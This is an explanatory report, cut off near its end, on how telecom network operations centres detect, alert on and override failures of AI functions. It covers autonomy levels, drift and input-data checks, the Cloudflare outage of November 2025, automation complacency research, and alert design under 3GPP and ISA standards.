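# Alert and Escalation Interfaces for Detecting and Overriding AI Failures in Network Operations Centres

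## How a network operations centre works and where AI enters

A network operations centre (NOC) is the room and on-shift team that a telecom or data-network operator uses to watch its network around the clock and respond to faults. The network's equipment constantly sends the NOC alarms, which are fault notices that a device or program produces whether or not anyone sees them. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), more alarms arrive in a day than control room staff can meaningfully read. Software therefore shows some of them to an engineer as alerts, which are notices that may need a response.

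Engineers used to write all the rules for that software by hand. Operators now use AI for part of the sorting and part of the diagnosis and repair that follow. They use models trained on the network's own measurements and, more recently, language models that can operate network tools. The engineers on shift are still responsible for the service. When the AI is wrong, they have to notice, override it and keep the network running, often while other faults are coming in.

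### One fault, from alarm to closure

Suppose an excavator cuts a buried fibre cable that serves forty mobile base stations. Within milliseconds the optical receivers at both ends lose their light, and each raises a loss-of-signal alarm. Then the consequences arrive. Routers raise alarms for dead interfaces and lost neighbours, the management system fails to reach the forty base stations and raises an alarm for each, and the monitoring of business customers' lines adds more. One physical fault can produce hundreds of alarms in a minute or two, and only the first pair point at the fibre. (If the cable is one side of a ring, traffic switches to the other side almost at once and customers notice nothing. The network has still lost its spare path, so the repair is still urgent.)

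A first-line engineer sees the alert, acknowledges it and checks the calendar of planned works, because a technician who unplugs a cable on purpose sets off the same alarms as a fault. If nothing is planned, the engineer opens a ticket, which is the record of an incident (a fault or group of faults that the team works on as one problem). The engineer then sets the incident's severity and runs the first checks from a written procedure. First-line engineers handle many kinds of problems quickly, and much of their work is deciding who should take each problem next.

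Second-line engineers specialise in one part of the network, such as radio, optical transmission or internet routing, and do most of the diagnosis. Here a transmission specialist works out that the hundreds of alarms share one origin, then finds the break by sending a pulse of light down the fibre and timing its reflection. A reflection that returns after 200 microseconds means the break is about 20 km away. The specialist moves traffic onto other routes with spare capacity and sends a field crew to the break.

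Third-line engineers are the operator's most expert staff and often work with the equipment manufacturer. They handle faults that no procedure covers, such as a bug in router software. They would join this incident only if the rerouted traffic behaved in a way that second line could not explain. Once the crew splices the fibre and the alarms clear, second line confirms that light levels and traffic are back to normal, and first line tells the customers and closes the ticket. Operators divide this work differently, and smaller ones merge first and second line.

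### Where AI enters, and what it may do there

For the engineer, the important difference between the AI functions along this path is whether each one informs, recommends or acts.

The earliest step is anomaly detection, in which a model trained on the normal behaviour of a link or a radio cell triggers an alert when measurements depart from it. This is useful for faults that cross no fixed threshold, such as a splice that loses slightly more light every week. It adds little when a fibre is cut cleanly, because the receivers detect the loss of light themselves. The model only raises alerts, and an engineer judges whether the departure matters.

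Alarm grouping software uses arrival times and the map of network connections to combine hundreds of alarms into one incident. It informs engineers, but it also controls which alarms appear on their main list, so an alarm placed in the wrong incident drops off that list.

A root-cause suggestion is the AI's proposed explanation of which fault produced the alarms ("fibre break between these two sites"). The suggestion is only a recommendation, which the engineer accepts or rejects. Operators publish few accuracy figures. PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026), a company press release, reports a 98.3% success rate for diagnoses in China Unicom's 5G core network. A Chinese research institute ran the test on live production data, which makes it better evidence than a demonstration. But the release does not define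 success, so the figure may count causes that engineers later confirmed or merely diagnoses that ran to the end. Even if it counts only confirmed causes, 17 in every 1,000 diagnoses failed.

Software that tunes radio settings acts on the network directly by changing antenna angles, transmission power and the thresholds at which a phone moves from one cell to the next. After the fibre cut, it could extend the coverage of neighbouring sites over part of the gap left by the forty silent ones. T-Mobile did something similar on a large scale in January 2026, when a winter storm cut power to more than a million customers in the United States. Its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to the company's technology chief, quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). Engineers probably could not have approved those one at a time. Human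 control over such a function has to come from the limits that engineers set beforehand and from the fallback, the switch from the AI function to a rule-based or manual method that does the same job.

The newest AI systems in network operations centres are agents, which are built on a language model and call tools over several steps, and which may change the network. *Optimizing NOC Operations Through an Agentic Approach* (2025), from the equipment vendor Cisco, describes an agent that starts work when a network event occurs or an engineer asks a question. It retrieves the written procedure for that type of fault, runs each step on the live devices, reads the output and arrives at a cause. In Cisco's example, the agent finds that somebody has shut down the wrong interface and can trigger the command that reopens it. A setting determines whether such an agent recommends or acts. Cisco has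 it carry out repairs with human approval "when needed" but does not specify which repairs need it. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, also a vendor's account, advises explicit approval thresholds before any production change in higher-risk parts of the network.

An AI agent cannot splice a cut fibre-optic cable. It can at most identify the break, reroute traffic and dispatch a repair crew.

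### Autonomy levels 0 to 5

The industry measures how automated operations are on a scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. The scale divides operations work into five activities: awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, decision on what to do, execution, and intent, which means setting the goal. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) marks whether people, the system, or both carry out each activity.

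| Level | Name | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation and maintenance | All five activities, with some help from monitoring tools |
| 1 | Assisted operation and maintenance | Analyse, decide and set goals; share awareness and execution |
| 2 | Partial autonomous network | Decide and set goals; share awareness and analysis |
| 3 | Conditional autonomous network | Set goals; share analysis and decisions |
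| 4 | High autonomous network | Share in setting goals, in selected scenarios |
| 5 | Full autonomous network | None of the five, in any scenario |

The word "share" doesn't specify how people and the system work together. 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, uses a similar human-and-system category in its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, but leaves out the pattern of collaboration because it depends on the scenario. Two operators could both reach Level 3 even if their engineers had very different jobs, with one requiring an engineer to approve every change and the other letting the AI proceed unless an engineer objects within ten minutes.

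Level 4 also leaves work for people in the operations centre. Under TM Forum's target for fault management at that level, the system repairs faults it can fix remotely, with manual review for some of them. For faults that need a site visit, such as a cut fibre, it diagnoses the problem and recommends what to do. TM Forum expects robots to take over site visits only at Level 5, and then only "in principle".

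A level also applies to one job in one part of the network, not to a whole company. According to Telecoms Tech News, the Australian operator NBN Co earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for managing the effects of a single weather condition on its fixed wireless service. The claim that no human intervenes there covers only the "standard operational flow", so engineers still need a way to handle anything outside it.

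### Where operators stood in 2026

Estimates of the typical operator's level differ by one level or more. According to Fierce Network, a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall. Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum on the scoring, places most at Level 1 to 2 when it counts the whole network. A study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% at Level 0 or 1. In the chip vendor NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations reported being between Levels 1 and 3.

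Much of this is self-assessment, and TM Forum has found its own scoring tool too subjective and too high-level. The disagreement matters less to the people on shift than it might seem, because every estimate puts the typical operator below Level 4, and at those levels people still make the decisions or share in them.

Operators are nonetheless earning more Level 4 certificates. In TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026), TM Forum's chief executive counted 53 across 20 operators, up from 15 across six a year earlier, with 87% from Asia. One of the newest went to Malaysia's Digital Nasional Berhad and its supplier Ericsson, for three of five categories of radio fault. The operator says those three make up 98% of its daily incidents, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). That figure reflects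 the number of incidents, not their severity, so the remaining 2% could include some of the most serious.

AI is also further along in finding faults than in changing the network, which bears on risk. Across 45 operators, whose scores were largely self-assessed, Bain found an average of 2.7 for fault management and 1.9 for network change management, the work of altering equipment and configurations. Many trials never reach live networks. *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS*, by the analyst Lam (2026), describes operators stuck with automation that looks compelling in controlled conditions but cannot move beyond them. A centre with no staff, which the trade press calls a "dark NOC", is a long way off according to Agile Telco (2026), because few operators would trust their systems to agents alone and non-routine work still needs people. Telecoms Tech News reports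 that the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from the handling of exceptions.

### RAN Guardian, an agent in live use

Deutsche Telekom put its RAN Guardian agent into service in Germany in November 2025. The agent only prepares the radio access network (RAN), the antennas and base stations that phones connect to, for crowds at public events. It consists of several agents built with Google's Gemini 2.5 language model, and Deutsche Telekom describes their work in three steps. One agent scans online directories and social media for upcoming events, estimates their size and location, and verifies its own findings. Another compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors load in real time and recommends measures where needed. A third carries out the measures by reallocating resources or adjusting configurations,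 and records each action and its outcome. Deutsche Telekom does not mention an engineer approving the recommended measures before the agent carries them out.

The results so far come from the operator itself. Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in the first month. During the Carnival season of February 2026, the agent identified around 130 large events, checked the 611 mobile sites that served them, and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The claims about speed are harder to use because their starting points differ and neither announcement includes a measurement method. At launch the company said that work of roughly an hour now took a few minutes, while Geelen reports a drop from hours to around a minute.

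Deutsche Telekom has not reported in either announcement how many of the actions made service worse or how many an engineer reversed. The system can also fail in a way that ordinary alarms would not reveal. If the first agent puts a street festival in the wrong district, the system prepares the wrong sites, and all the equipment works normally until the crowd arrives somewhere else. Deutsche Telekom has begun to extend RAN Guardian to the Czech Republic and Croatia. It has also developed a successor, MINDR, to diagnose and repair problems across the radio, transport and core networks together, with first production releases planned for later in 2026.

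### Five kinds of AI failure

An AI function in a NOC can fail in five ways that call for different responses from the engineer.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The AI raises an alert where no fault exists | Traffic on a link drops to zero because engineers emptied it for planned work, and the anomaly detector flags an outage |
| Miss | A real fault produces no alert | A splice degrades for weeks, and the detector stays silent until the link fails |
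| Wrong cause | The root-cause suggestion names the wrong fault | The AI blames a power cut at forty base stations when a severed cable has isolated them |
| Harmful action | A change that the AI makes or triggers worsens service | An agent reroutes traffic from the cut cable onto a nearly full link and slows customers whom the cut had not touched |
| Gradual loss of accuracy | The network drifts away from the conditions on which the model was trained | An operator adds hundreds of 5G sites, and a model trained on the old network misjudges their traffic more often each month |

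These failures differ most in what an engineer can see on the screen. A false alarm is visible, so an engineer can check it and dismiss it. Checking takes time, and frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows long exposure to alerts that need no action. A missed fault gives the engineer nothing to check. An alert that names the wrong cause looks the same as a correct one until other evidence contradicts it, and by then a crew may be taking a generator to a site that has power.

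One failure can also lead to another. An agent that acts on a wrong cause will probably take a harmful action, and at the higher autonomy levels no person checks the diagnosis before the agent acts. An action can also do harm when the diagnosis is correct, as the rerouting example shows. Gradual loss of accuracy shows up only as a slow rise in the other four failures, so it is easy to mistake for bad luck. Poor data can produce similar errors from the first day. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that 61% of survey respondents called data quality very challenging.

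A NOC without AI is not necessarily safer. TM Forum attributes the overwhelming majority of today's network outages to human error during changes, though it gives no figure and its members sell and buy automation. Still, a fair test of an AI function compares its failures with those of the engineers and hand-written rules that would otherwise do the job.

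## How operators can tell that the AI has failed

When a router loses power, it stops responding and the management system raises an alarm. A traffic-forecasting model that no longer fits the network may trigger no alarm, because it still produces a forecast for every link, on time and in the right format, and the software that uses the forecasts accepts them. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as degrading silently. Their accuracy falls without any error signal, and operators often lack the correct answers they would need to detect it.

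Operators therefore have to look outside the AI function for evidence that it has failed. Some of this evidence arrives within seconds, and some only after a repair crew reports back.

### Comparing predictions with later measurements

The most direct check is to store each prediction and compare it with what the network then did. 3GPP's 5G standards support this for models that predict the best radio beam, meaning the direction in which a base station should focus its signal to reach a phone. The phone measures the actual strength of the beams, and the system counts how often one of the strongest was among the model's top choices. *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang et al., 2025) proposes two controllers that act on such scores. A fast one at the base station switches models or temporarily returns to a non-AI procedure, while a slower one in the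 management system handles retraining.

How soon operators can tell that the AI was wrong depends on what it predicts. A beam prediction can be checked almost immediately. A forecast for the next hour takes an hour to check, and operators need many such forecasts to distinguish a decline in accuracy from chance errors. A root-cause suggestion can't be checked until a crew finds the fault and someone records the actual cause in the ticket. When a detector misses a fault, operators learn of it only if an engineer traces a later outage back to the missing alert.

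Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence needed to check it. If a model forecasts congestion and an agent reroutes traffic in time, the congestion never appears and a correct forecast looks like an error.

A model's score can also rise when the model no longer suits its surroundings. Huang and colleagues simulated a model that compresses phones' reports on radio conditions, and moved it from one type of city environment to another. Its score could rise because the new radio conditions were simpler, even though a model trained for the new environment did about 10% better. An alert triggered by a falling score would have missed this mismatch.

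Published accuracy figures are little help in predicting how fast a model's accuracy will decline. According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey of models that predict network performance, most studies assume a fixed training set and evaluate the model once.

### Watching the inputs for drift

Where correct answers arrive late or never, an operator can compare the data now entering the model with the data from its training. If x stands for the inputs and y for the correct answer, their joint distribution splits into two parts:

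P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

A drift detector that receives no correct answers can track only P(x), how often each input occurs. It misses a change confined to P(y | x), which describes the right answer for each input. Suppose a software update halves the traffic that a router can carry before it drops packets. The traffic measurements look the same as last month's, but a level that used to be harmless should now trigger an alert. The detector can also raise an alert when the model has not failed. For example, a public holiday changes traffic everywhere, but the model may handle holidays well.

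Many detectors compare a recent window of data with an older one. As Tziouvaras and colleagues point out, a small window overreacts to noise and a large one delays detection. One of their own detectors takes a different approach:

1. It runs the deployed model on new data and keeps only the model's most confident answers.
2. It treats those answers as correct and uses them to retrain a small classifier that first learned from the original data.
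3. It measures how far the classifier's accuracy on the new data departs from its accuracy on the old. A large enough gap signals that the deployed model needs retraining.

They tested this detector and a second one on two tasks, locating devices by radio signal and spotting faulty wireless links. The detectors scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on F1, which combines precision with the share of real cases caught and has a maximum of 1, beating the strongest older method by up to 0.24. But the drift in both tests came from categories missing from the training data, such as new locations, so the results are weaker evidence for a network whose traffic shifts slightly every month. The method also relies on the model's own answers, so it would still miss the router example above.

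Averages over a whole network can also hide drift. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes that drift may affect only certain cells or travel corridors while the overall distribution looks stable. For example, a new stadium might change the traffic of 20 cells in a network of 10,000, which is only 0.2% of them. Operators therefore need to run the comparison area by area.

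### Checking for missing, stale or wrong data

An AI function can also fail because its input data is wrong, even when the model itself is sound. The best evidence comes from wide-area networks, which carry traffic over long distances, often between data centres. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer et al., 2026) examined the reports on all major outages at one large cloud provider between 2019 and 2024. In over a third of the outages, the software that chooses traffic routes had received inputs that did not match the actual state of the network. That software uses a conventional algorithm rather than a learned model, but an AI function that draws on the same data would face the same errors.

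In one outage, a bug introduced by an update caused the programs that map the network to stop waiting for every router to reply. The finished map lacked roughly a third of the available capacity. The routing software then calculated the best routes for this incomplete map, and the real network became congested. The provider's input checks tested whether the map or any region of it was empty, so they did not detect the missing capacity.

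The easiest improvement is to show how old the newest data is and how many devices are reporting. This catches a stalled feed within one or two collection intervals, but it misses data that is fresh, complete and wrong. CrossCheck, built by Krentsel and colleagues, looks for such errors by comparing the inputs with raw counters from the routers. The bytes that leave one end of a link should match the bytes that arrive at the other, and traffic that enters the network for a given destination should appear on every link along its path. A wrong traffic table causes mismatches all over the network, whereas one faulty counter causes a local mismatch. The system keeps its data in a separate database and finishes each check within about ten seconds.

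Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck alongside a live network for four weeks without letting it affect routing. It raised no false alerts and caught the one known case of bad input, a bug that doubled every traffic figure in a copy of the database. Staff took most of three days to find that bug by hand. One incident is weak evidence of how many real errors the system would catch, so the simulations matter more here. When the simulations removed traffic from the inputs, CrossCheck detected every error of 5% or more of total traffic and 74% of errors between 2% and 3%.

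Avoiding false alerts is as important as detecting failures. With one check every five minutes, a false-alert rate of 1% would interrupt engineers, nearly always unnecessarily, about three times a day.

### Simple rules and outside tests

CrossCheck cannot detect a model that draws the wrong conclusion from correct data. A simple rule that runs in parallel with the AI can catch some of these errors. The rule might be "the same as this hour last week" for a traffic forecast, or a fixed limit on signal loss for fault detection.

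Differences between the rule and the AI appear as soon as both have run, but a difference alone doesn't show which one is wrong. It may be the rule, since operators buy AI for the cases that simple rules handle badly. The rate of differences is usually more informative than any single one. If the rule and the AI normally differ on 2% of links and today differ on 15%, something has changed. The exception is a severe fault, such as a total loss of signal, that the rule detects and the AI does not. An engineer should hear about that immediately.

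Comparing the model with a rule also helps with the misleading score in Huang and colleagues' simulation. When conditions become easier, the rule's accuracy will probably rise too, so an operator can watch the model's lead over the rule instead of the model's score alone. The rule needs its own data feed. If both use a faulty collector that reports zero traffic, both will treat a busy link as quiet, and the comparison won't reveal the error. The rule also misses slow faults that stay inside its limits.

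Service tests do not depend on the AI or the rule. A small program places a call or loads a web page every minute or so and records whether it worked. It can detect a failure within minutes whatever the cause, but only on the routes and services it tests, and customers may notice the problem just as soon. It does not identify the component at fault, and it misses the loss of a spare path because the service still works. Customer complaints cover places that no test reaches, but they arrive later, and the NOC may need several before anyone recognises a pattern.

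### What 3GPP TS 28.105 lets an operator obtain

3GPP has standardised access to some of this information in its specification TS 28.105. ETSI's *TS 128 105* (2025) is the European publication of version 19.3.0. Under clause 6.5.1, the system that manages an AI function must be able to give an authorised user:

- the AI's output;
- an evaluation of that output against a defined set of metrics;
- performance data on the model or the AI function;
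- information about the actions that the output triggered;
- a channel for feedback on how well the output met the user's expectations.

The evaluation compares the AI's output with related network measurements, and the operator may set how often this happens for a given model. If something acts on the output, the clause also calls for evaluating the resulting network performance. This partly solves the problem of forecasts that look wrong because someone acted on them. The information about triggered actions is probably the most useful item for engineers on shift, because they can check whether service dropped just after the AI changed something.

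The clause specifies management capabilities, not screens. The authorised user may be another program, and a supplier could meet every requirement through a software interface that no engineer on shift ever opens. Clause 6.5.1 also sets no accuracy limit at which someone must receive an alert and no requirement to check inputs for drift or age. (Another clause covers activating and deactivating AI functions.)

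### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Its bot detector, a machine-learning model, scores each web request on whether a program or a person sent it. Cloudflare (2025) traced its worst outage since 2019 to a faulty input file for this model in its post-mortem. The bot detector does not diagnose network faults, but the same kind of failure could affect any AI function that depends on regularly updated data.

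Cloudflare's model recognises bots using traits listed in a file. The company's systems rebuild this file every five minutes and send it to every machine in the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that builds the file then began to return duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 traits to more than the software's limit of 200. Where machines ran the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, it crashed and visitors received error pages.

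| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customer traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers begin to investigate, starting with errors in a storage service |
| 13:05 | They route two affected services around the fault, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the bot detector's file is the trigger |
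| 14:24 | They stop the distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place and most services work again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Detection took three minutes from the first error in this timeline, and finding the cause took another two hours and six minutes. Engineers first investigated the storage service, which was failing because of the fault.

Two signs also suggested an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Then Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely outside Cloudflare's own infrastructure, went down. This was a coincidence, but some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

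Outside tests provided an early clue. The monitoring vendor ThousandEyes reports in *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025) that many sites that relied on Cloudflare were returning a "500" error within minutes. That code means a server received the request but failed to process it, so the connections were working. It did not identify the bot detector as the cause, and a server under attack can return the same code.

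The failure was harder to notice on machines running the older traffic software. They produced no error pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Counting how many requests received each score would have exposed the fault, since scores vary in ordinary traffic.

The outage also affected the tools that people needed to respond to it. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and its debugging systems used so much processing power that they slowed the network further. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates as strictly as files from users and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network.

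### Why people miss the failures of reliable automation

Cloudflare's engineers at least knew that something was wrong. On an ordinary shift, the AI may have been right for weeks, and the engineer has to notice when it is wrong. This depends on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, and on situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. Both tend to decline when automation does the work.

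Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a flight simulator and manage its fuel by hand over four 30-minute sessions. Automation watched for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently at any level of reliability. Competing work therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, and engineers in a NOC nearly always have some.

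How much work the automation takes over also matters. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students three half-hour scenarios in simulated air traffic control, with 30 pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. For half the students, automation highlighted aircraft that might conflict and left the decision to them. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups it failed on the same six pairs, which made it 80% reliable. Students whose automation resolved conflicts itself were slower to resolve the ones it missed.

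Across both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual, although an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues had linked rising trust to slower responses. Asking engineers how much they trust the AI is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will catch its failures.

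A NOC would probably soon stop using an AI function that failed one time in five. A more reliable function fails less often, but it also gives operators less reason to watch for failures. The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

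Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to experts in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and found no support for the idea that more automation makes failures harder to handle. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the test was unsuitable because a valve in the plant failed, not the automation supporting the operators. They also doubted that eight crews per condition were enough to reveal a difference. Their own meta-analysis of 18 studies had found that more automation improved routine work but reduced situation awareness and worsened performance after a failure. But they accept that few of those studies involved real operators and that the question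 remains open for real workplaces.

Expertise is unlikely to protect engineers fully against complacency. The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency among both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Until someone tests this in a NOC, operators should assume that engineers with other work to do will miss some AI failures visible on screen.

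### An AI status panel

A status panel that someone has to watch would have the same weakness, so the panel should raise an alert when a check fails. Each line of the panel also needs a data source outside the AI function. The trigger values in the design below are starting points for an operator to tune and do not come from a trial.

| What the panel shows | Independent source | What triggers an alert |
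|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors of the AI and of a simple rule, by area | Later measurements from network equipment | The AI's error exceeds the rule's for three evaluation periods in a row |
| Age and completeness of the inputs | Device timestamps and the equipment inventory | Data is more than two collection intervals old, or devices stop reporting outside planned works |
| Match between the inputs and raw counters | A separate database of router counters | Two checks in a row fail |
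| Change in the inputs since training, by area | A stored sample of the training data | The change passes its limit while forecast errors are rising |
| Mix of the AI's outputs | A counter outside the AI's software | Nearly all outputs take one value, or the AI is silent for unusually long |
| Differences between the AI and the non-AI function | A rule-based function with its own data feed | The rule detects a loss of service and the AI does not, or differences reach three times their normal rate |
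| Results of service tests | Test programs outside the network | A test fails twice and the AI shows no related incident |
| Recent changes by the AI and by people | Configuration records from equipment and databases | Service worsens within an hour of a change |

Input drift on its own should open a ticket for the team that maintains the model, because the engineer on shift can do little about it and the model may still be accurate. Waiting for a check to fail twice in a row before alerting reduces false alerts but delays each alert by one more interval. That delay is reasonable for a check that runs every few minutes, but not for a total loss of service.

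The panel can fail too. Each line should show the time of its last completed check and change to "unknown" when its data stops, because an hour-old green light is worse than no light. The panel should also run on separate machines with a separate login, so that engineers can still open it when the network is down.

The list of changes has to include work on the systems that feed the AI. At Cloudflare, people caused the outage by changing a database 23 minutes before the first errors, so a list of the AI's own actions would not have included the change.

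## What an alert should contain

When a check on the status panel fails or the AI finds a fault, the engineer gets an alert of perhaps one line. From this, the engineer has to work out what is wrong, whether to believe the alert and what to do. The telecom industry settled most of the alarm format in 1992, long before learned models raised alarms. The format describes faults well but omits much of what an engineer needs to judge an AI.

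### The standard alarm record

The 1992 standard is X.733, from the International Telecommunication Union. 3GPP took it as the basis for TS 28.111, its current specification for fault management. In the edition that ETSI published in November 2025, an alarm is a record with 31 possible fields, and only eight of them are mandatory for every alarm. Four fields matter most to the person reading it:

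| Field | What it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived severity | How urgently the alarm needs attention: critical, major, minor, warning or indeterminate (and "cleared" once the condition ends) | Mandatory |
| Probable cause | The most specific category that applies, from a standard list | Mandatory |
| Threshold information | The measurement that crossed a limit, its value and the limit | Optional |
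| Proposed repair actions | One or more suggested fixes, if the system knows the cause | Optional |

An alarm that gives a cause and a severity, but no supporting measurement or suggested action, can still meet the 3GPP standard. *Rel 19 CR 28.111 Clarify FM behavior*, a proposed 3GPP amendment to the next release, keeps the fields for the measurement and the suggested action optional.

The probable-cause field is also a poor place for an AI's root-cause suggestion. The system treats two alarms as the same only if they match on the affected object, the alarm type, the probable cause and, where present, a further detail called the specific problem. If an AI enters a power cut as the probable cause and changes it to a severed cable ten minutes later, the system adds a second alarm, and the first stays on the list until something clears it. Suppliers should keep this field for what the equipment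 reported and put the AI's explanation where it can be updated without creating a new alarm.

### The rule that an alert needs a response

TS 28.111 defines an alarm as a fault, error or failure that requires attention or reaction "by an operator or some machine". 3GPP's *Management and orchestration; Fault Management (FM)* (2025), a Release 19 text, uses the same wording. The definition is broad enough to include notices that no person needs to see.

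Control rooms in refineries and power stations follow a narrower rule from the ISA-18.2 standard, which uses "alarm" for what a NOC engineer would call an alert. *Alarm Management*, a guide by the consultancy exida, explains the definition phrase by phrase. The notice must be audible or visible, and it must be for the operator, which rules out information meant for a manager or a maintenance technician. It must indicate a problem, so a pump that has stopped in normal operation does not qualify. It must also require a timely response.

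The operator's response to an alert can be a check. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, in guidance quoted by Power Magazine, says the purpose of an alarm system is to direct attention to conditions "requiring timely assessment or action". The inclusion of assessment matters for AI alerts because many of them require only a second look. "Compare the light level on this splice with last week's before the end of the shift" fits this description, but "be aware of a possible anomaly" gives the operator no specific check to make and no deadline.

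Part of the network industry has adopted a similar rule. *A YANG Data Model for Alarm Management* (Vallin and Bjorklund, 2019), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, restricts alarms to undesirable states that require corrective action, to exclude general events. Vallin and Bjorklund write that telecom standards had dealt mostly with alarm protocols, while the process industry had documented what makes an alarm usable.

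Notices that fail the test still need somewhere to go. Rockwell Automation, a control-system vendor, sorts notices by whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operator must act. (It reserves the word "alert" for abnormal conditions that need no action, which is narrower than the usual sense in a NOC.) Applied to an AI function, the scheme might look like this:

| Kind of notice | Example | Where it should go |
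|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, needs action | A cell drops calls after the AI changes its settings | The engineer's alert list |
| Expected, needs action | An agent asks for approval of a planned software update | An approval queue |
| Abnormal, needs no action | The AI has reversed its own change and service is normal | A log that someone reviews every day |
| Expected, needs no action | The nightly retraining of a model has finished | A log |

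*Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, classes notices that do not meet the definition of an alarm as nuisance alarms.

Process plants apply the rule before an alarm goes live. According to an ISA technical report, staff compare each proposed alarm with the plant's criteria and, if it qualifies, document its trigger value, cause, consequence and operator action. exida also includes the time available to respond. Documenting alerts in advance is harder with an anomaly detector, which can raise an alert about a combination of measurements that nobody has thought of. Vallin and Bjorklund describe the same risk with alarm types that users define while a system is running, which surprise operators and may have no procedure. They propose making the system publish every possible alarm type in advance. An AI supplier could publish a short list of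 alert types, including one for "unexplained anomaly" with a procedure that lists what the engineer should check first and whom to call.

### What an AI-generated alert has to add

An alarm from an optical receiver reports a loss of light. An alert from an AI function may combine that fact with a guess about the cause and a report of a change the AI has already made. The engineer needs to be able to tell these apart, but the standard record only partly helps.

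| Addition | Why the engineer needs it | Nearest field in TS 28.111 |
|---|---|---|
| What the equipment observed, kept apart from what the AI inferred | The observation may be right when the inference is wrong | Threshold information, for the observation |
| Confidence, and what it refers to | To decide how much checking to do first | None |
| Evidence, with links to raw data | To check the claim without relying on the AI's summary | List of related notifications |
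| Age of the data | An alert based on old data may describe a fault that has ended | A marker for unreliable parts of the alarm list |
| Model version | A recent update may explain a series of bad alerts | None |
| Actions the AI has already taken | To avoid repeating or working against them | Record of state changes, in part |
| Deadline for a decision | To choose which alert to open first | None |
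| Available responses, including "do nothing" | To act without searching for a procedure | Proposed repair actions |

Suppliers can send the missing items in a field for vendor-specific information, but 3GPP leaves suppliers to define most of that information themselves. Two products could both send "confidence 0.9" to the same screen, where one value is a 90% chance that the fault exists and the other is a raw score that can't be read as a probability. An operator that buys from several suppliers has to set the definitions in its contracts.

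Links to raw data are most useful when they lead to a quick test that could prove the AI wrong. The City of Tulsa's alarm standard puts confirmation under the same heading as cause and corrective action. To check the AI's diagnosis of a power cut at forty base stations, an operator might only need to look at the battery readings. Showing several possible causes, each with its own evidence, raises further design questions.

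An alert's deadline should be based on conditions in the network, such as when a site's batteries will run out. If the software gives every alert fifteen minutes, engineers will learn to ignore the deadline.

"Do nothing" is on the list because it is often the right choice and its consequences can't be guessed by the engineer. The alert should state whether the proposed change will go ahead if the engineer does nothing. The software should also distinguish an engineer who chose to do nothing from one who never opened the alert, because a log that records only actions would show no difference between them.

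### What overseers asked to see

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who had just overseen an AI what they would want on the screen. They ran four workshops with three participants each, two with computer science students who had worked as tutors and two with psychology researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students. All 12 had graded student work before, and none came from network operations.

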